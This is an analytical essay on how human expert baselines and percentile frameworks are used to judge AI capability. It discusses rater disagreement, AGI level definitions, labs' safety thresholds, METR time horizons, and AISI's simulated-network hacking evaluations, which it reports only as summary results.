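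One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This plausible objection is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1. The raters gave almost full marks to a different critique, that the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true.

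Few questions in the dataset have an answer that everyone accepts, so the standard is what the raters thought, and mostly what one of them thought. Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and at least 444 of the critiques have no second rater. One of the dataset's two scoring methods compares a model's ranking of critiques with hers. For each text, it takes every pair of critiques and counts an error if the model puts them in the wrong order:

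error = sum of the gaps between her scores for the wrongly ordered pairs / number of pairs

Suppose Cooper gives three critiques scores of 1.00, 0.35 and 0.05. A model that swaps the last two has an error of 0.30 / 3, or 0.10. A model that ranks the worst critique first and keeps the other two in order has an error of (0.95 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.42. On this measure, a model does worse than people if it agrees with Cooper less than her colleagues do.

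Cooper and colleagues discussed their largest disagreements and could then add revised ratings while keeping the originals, which is a sensible way to catch something one rater overlooked. They also warn that a model could score quite well merely by recognising writing styles, because critiques written by models are mostly weak and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. This problem favours the models, so it can't explain why they fell short.

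### When experts disagree and feedback is slow

Agreement with experts can also mislead evaluators about which judge is best. Suppose two philosophers' ratings each have a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality of arguments, and an AI's ratings have a correlation of 0.9. If all their errors are independent, the philosophers' ratings correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and the AI's correlate with each philosopher's at 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), so the AI correctly looks better than a human rater. But if the philosophers trained together and share some mistakes, their correlation with each other might rise to 0.8. The AI's ratings would still correlate with theirs at 0.63, so it would look worse than either philosopher even though it is the best of the three.

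Evaluators could reduce this problem by recruiting raters from rival schools of thought, but those raters would agree less, so a stable average would require more of them. In most fields, evaluators can settle such disputes by waiting for the results. That doesn't help much with choosing a research direction, because the results may take three years to arrive, and the model will be obsolete by then.

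When feedback is slow or unclear, professionals learn little from experience, evaluators are unsure which professionals to recruit, and models are harder to train. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This gives some reason to expect AI to be weakest where human baselines are least trustworthy.

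### What it would take to show the 90th percentile

Under Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework, a system is "Competent" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the next level, at the 99th percentile, as "Virtuoso", while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists it as "Exceptional". Both give the same threshold for "Expert".

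The framework rates a system's generality separately from its performance. The version of the table reproduced in the 2024 paper lists spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly among its examples of "Expert Narrow AI". A grammar checker may well find more misplaced commas than 90% of skilled writers do, but it can't do the rest of an editor's job. No system had reached the other extreme, "Expert AGI". An expert claims adjuster falls somewhere between the two. *Defining AI Agents* reports a criticism of this division into narrow and general by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five levels based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. Their approach seems better suited to occupations.

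A percentile also needs a test and a sample of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits the framework and finds that it describes what future tests should be like but provides none that an evaluator could run. The framework also has no outside body to verify claims, and a company that wants its own systems to rank highly helped write it.

The evaluator must first decide who counts as a skilled adult, for example everyone who works full-time as a claims adjuster, and then test a random sample of them. If a system is exactly at the 90th percentile, its chance of outscoring all *n* people in the sample is 0.9^*n*. That chance falls below 5% when *n* is 29, so a system that beats 29 randomly chosen adjusters is very probably above the 90th percentile. The same reasoning gives the other numbers here:

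| Level | People needed if the system beats everyone | People needed if one person beats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent (50th percentile) | 5 | 8 |
| Expert (90th percentile) | 29 | 46 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 473 |

Few expert baselines are this large. ABC-Bench, for instance, had 9 to 13 biologists on each task. Beating all 13 would show with the same confidence only that a system was above about the 79th percentile. Even that assumes the biologists were a random sample of their profession, but evaluators test whoever agrees to take part, which often excludes the busiest professionals.

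Google DeepMind's 2026 follow-up, by Burnell and colleagues, gives a separate percentile for each mental ability and compares systems with ordinary adults, so a given percentile means something different than it did in the older framework. Suppose one adult in 20 has a skill, and everyone who has it is better at it than everyone who doesn't. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults would then be at only the 80th percentile of skilled adults. That is below "Expert" in the older framework, which in this example would require the 99.5th percentile of all adults.

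Separate percentiles at least show where a system is weak, which a single score can hide. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which takes a well-educated adult as its standard, combines ten equally weighted abilities into one score. A system with full marks on nine and zero on the tenth would get 90%. If the tenth were memory, the insurance company's AI adjuster would forget every claim overnight. Burnell and colleagues say nobody has yet established how a weakness in one ability affects real work.

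### "Entry-level" and "mid-career" in safety policies

The safety thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI refer to seniority without giving percentiles. The tests in this table are suggestions for how a company could check each threshold directly:

| Threshold | A direct test |
| --- | --- |
| Fully automates entry-level research work (Anthropic, 2025) | Give the system and several new researchers the same assignments for three months, and have supervisors compare the results |
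| Equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant (OpenAI, 2025) | Give some teams the system and others a human assistant, chosen at random, and compare what the teams produce |
| Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost (Anthropic, 2026) | Let the system run a research group for several months without staff |
| Does what a team would otherwise need a world-leading specialist for (Anthropic, 2026, chemical and biological weapons) | Give some teams the system and others a leading specialist, on a harmless project that needs similar skills |

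A model could meet OpenAI's "mid-career" threshold before the "entry-level" one, even though the job title is more senior. OpenAI's wording describes an assistant, so a human researcher still chooses the problem and notices when a result looks wrong. Fully automating a junior researcher's work means handling all of it, including the vague instructions and the surprises.

The tests would also take three months, which is almost as long as METR's time horizons have recently taken to double, so a better model might be available before the supervisors finished. METR had ten business days and five tasks for its preliminary evaluation of Opus 5.5. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

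Acceleration is easier to connect to safety than seniority is, but it doesn't require an expert-level system. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

If AI does half of the work of research, the research goes twice as fast, and if it does 80%, the research goes five times as fast. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A system could double the pace by taking over the programming while people still made every decision about what to study. That system would fail a test of whether it could replace a researcher, but whatever dangers the next models pose would still arrive sooner.

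### The case that tests overstate ability

Witkin argues that METR's time horizons are almost no help in judging whether AI could replace professionals. METR's researchers rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder, and none of the models in the original results succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been presented as the main finding. His point is fair for the early results, but those models are long out of date, and messier tasks may also be longer.

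He also thinks that the human times are too long, partly because METR paid people by the hour ($50 to $100), so slower workers earned more. But METR also offered the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. At $80 an hour and an average of five hours, the bonus would be $400. Working an extra hour would then raise a person's expected pay only if it lowered their chance of being fastest by less than 20 percentage points. The bonus therefore gave good reason to hurry only to people who still had a real chance of winning it.

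Better evidence comes from 50 recordings that METR's researchers watched. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes short tasks look longer than they are, so weak models look more capable and progress looks slower. Witkin expects long tasks to distort progress in the opposite direction, because a suitable specialist would have saved the most time on them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. One reader replied to his article that critics should predict the results of a better-run baseline, so that somebody could test the prediction.

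Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct comparison with real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR-style horizons from a general index of benchmark scores and compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best systems of September 2026, he gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

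The 26.7 hours look too high. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, so the models' horizon at 80% reliability must be shorter. If it is a fifth as long, as it was for earlier models, it is 5.4 hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's figure.

Two differences between tests and offices could account for most of the gap. METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, so if OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own staff would take, it would assign much shorter times to the same work. Some requests at work are also impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% are, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of them all. On a typical METR curve (with b = 0.6), that makes the horizon about five times shorter. A factor of five from each cause would produce a 25-fold gap even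 if METR had measured the models' skill correctly. The gap would still matter to an employer whose staff are that fast and whose requests are that often impossible.

### The case that tests understate ability

Evaluators often restrict the models they test. AISI warns that its cap of 2.5 million tokens on the shorter hacking tasks and its simple agent setup understate what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expects that even more would help.

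These networks are also the closest thing in AISI's tests to a whole project, because the model has to get every stage of an attack right. One attack has 32 steps. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six. If every step had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from just 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain some of the difference, but the newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before.

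The same arithmetic applies to paid work. A client who commissions a brochure wants every part to be correct, including the text, layout and picture rights. If a project has ten such parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it delivers an acceptable brochure 35% of the time. At 97% per part, it succeeds 74% of the time. Whole-project tests can therefore make an agent look almost useless shortly before it becomes very useful. Although a poor result is a good guide to what clients can buy today, it doesn't reliably predict what they will be able to buy in a year.

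Larger budgets and better setups address the complaint that models can do isolated tasks but can't combine them, but they don't make the tasks more realistic. AISI's simulated companies were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. AISI is now adding active defences, which will test whether a model can cope with an opponent who reacts.

More computing may also improve models' judgement less than it improves their hacking. When Cooper and colleagues let models from 2025 reason at length before rating philosophical arguments, the models' ratings usually didn't improve.
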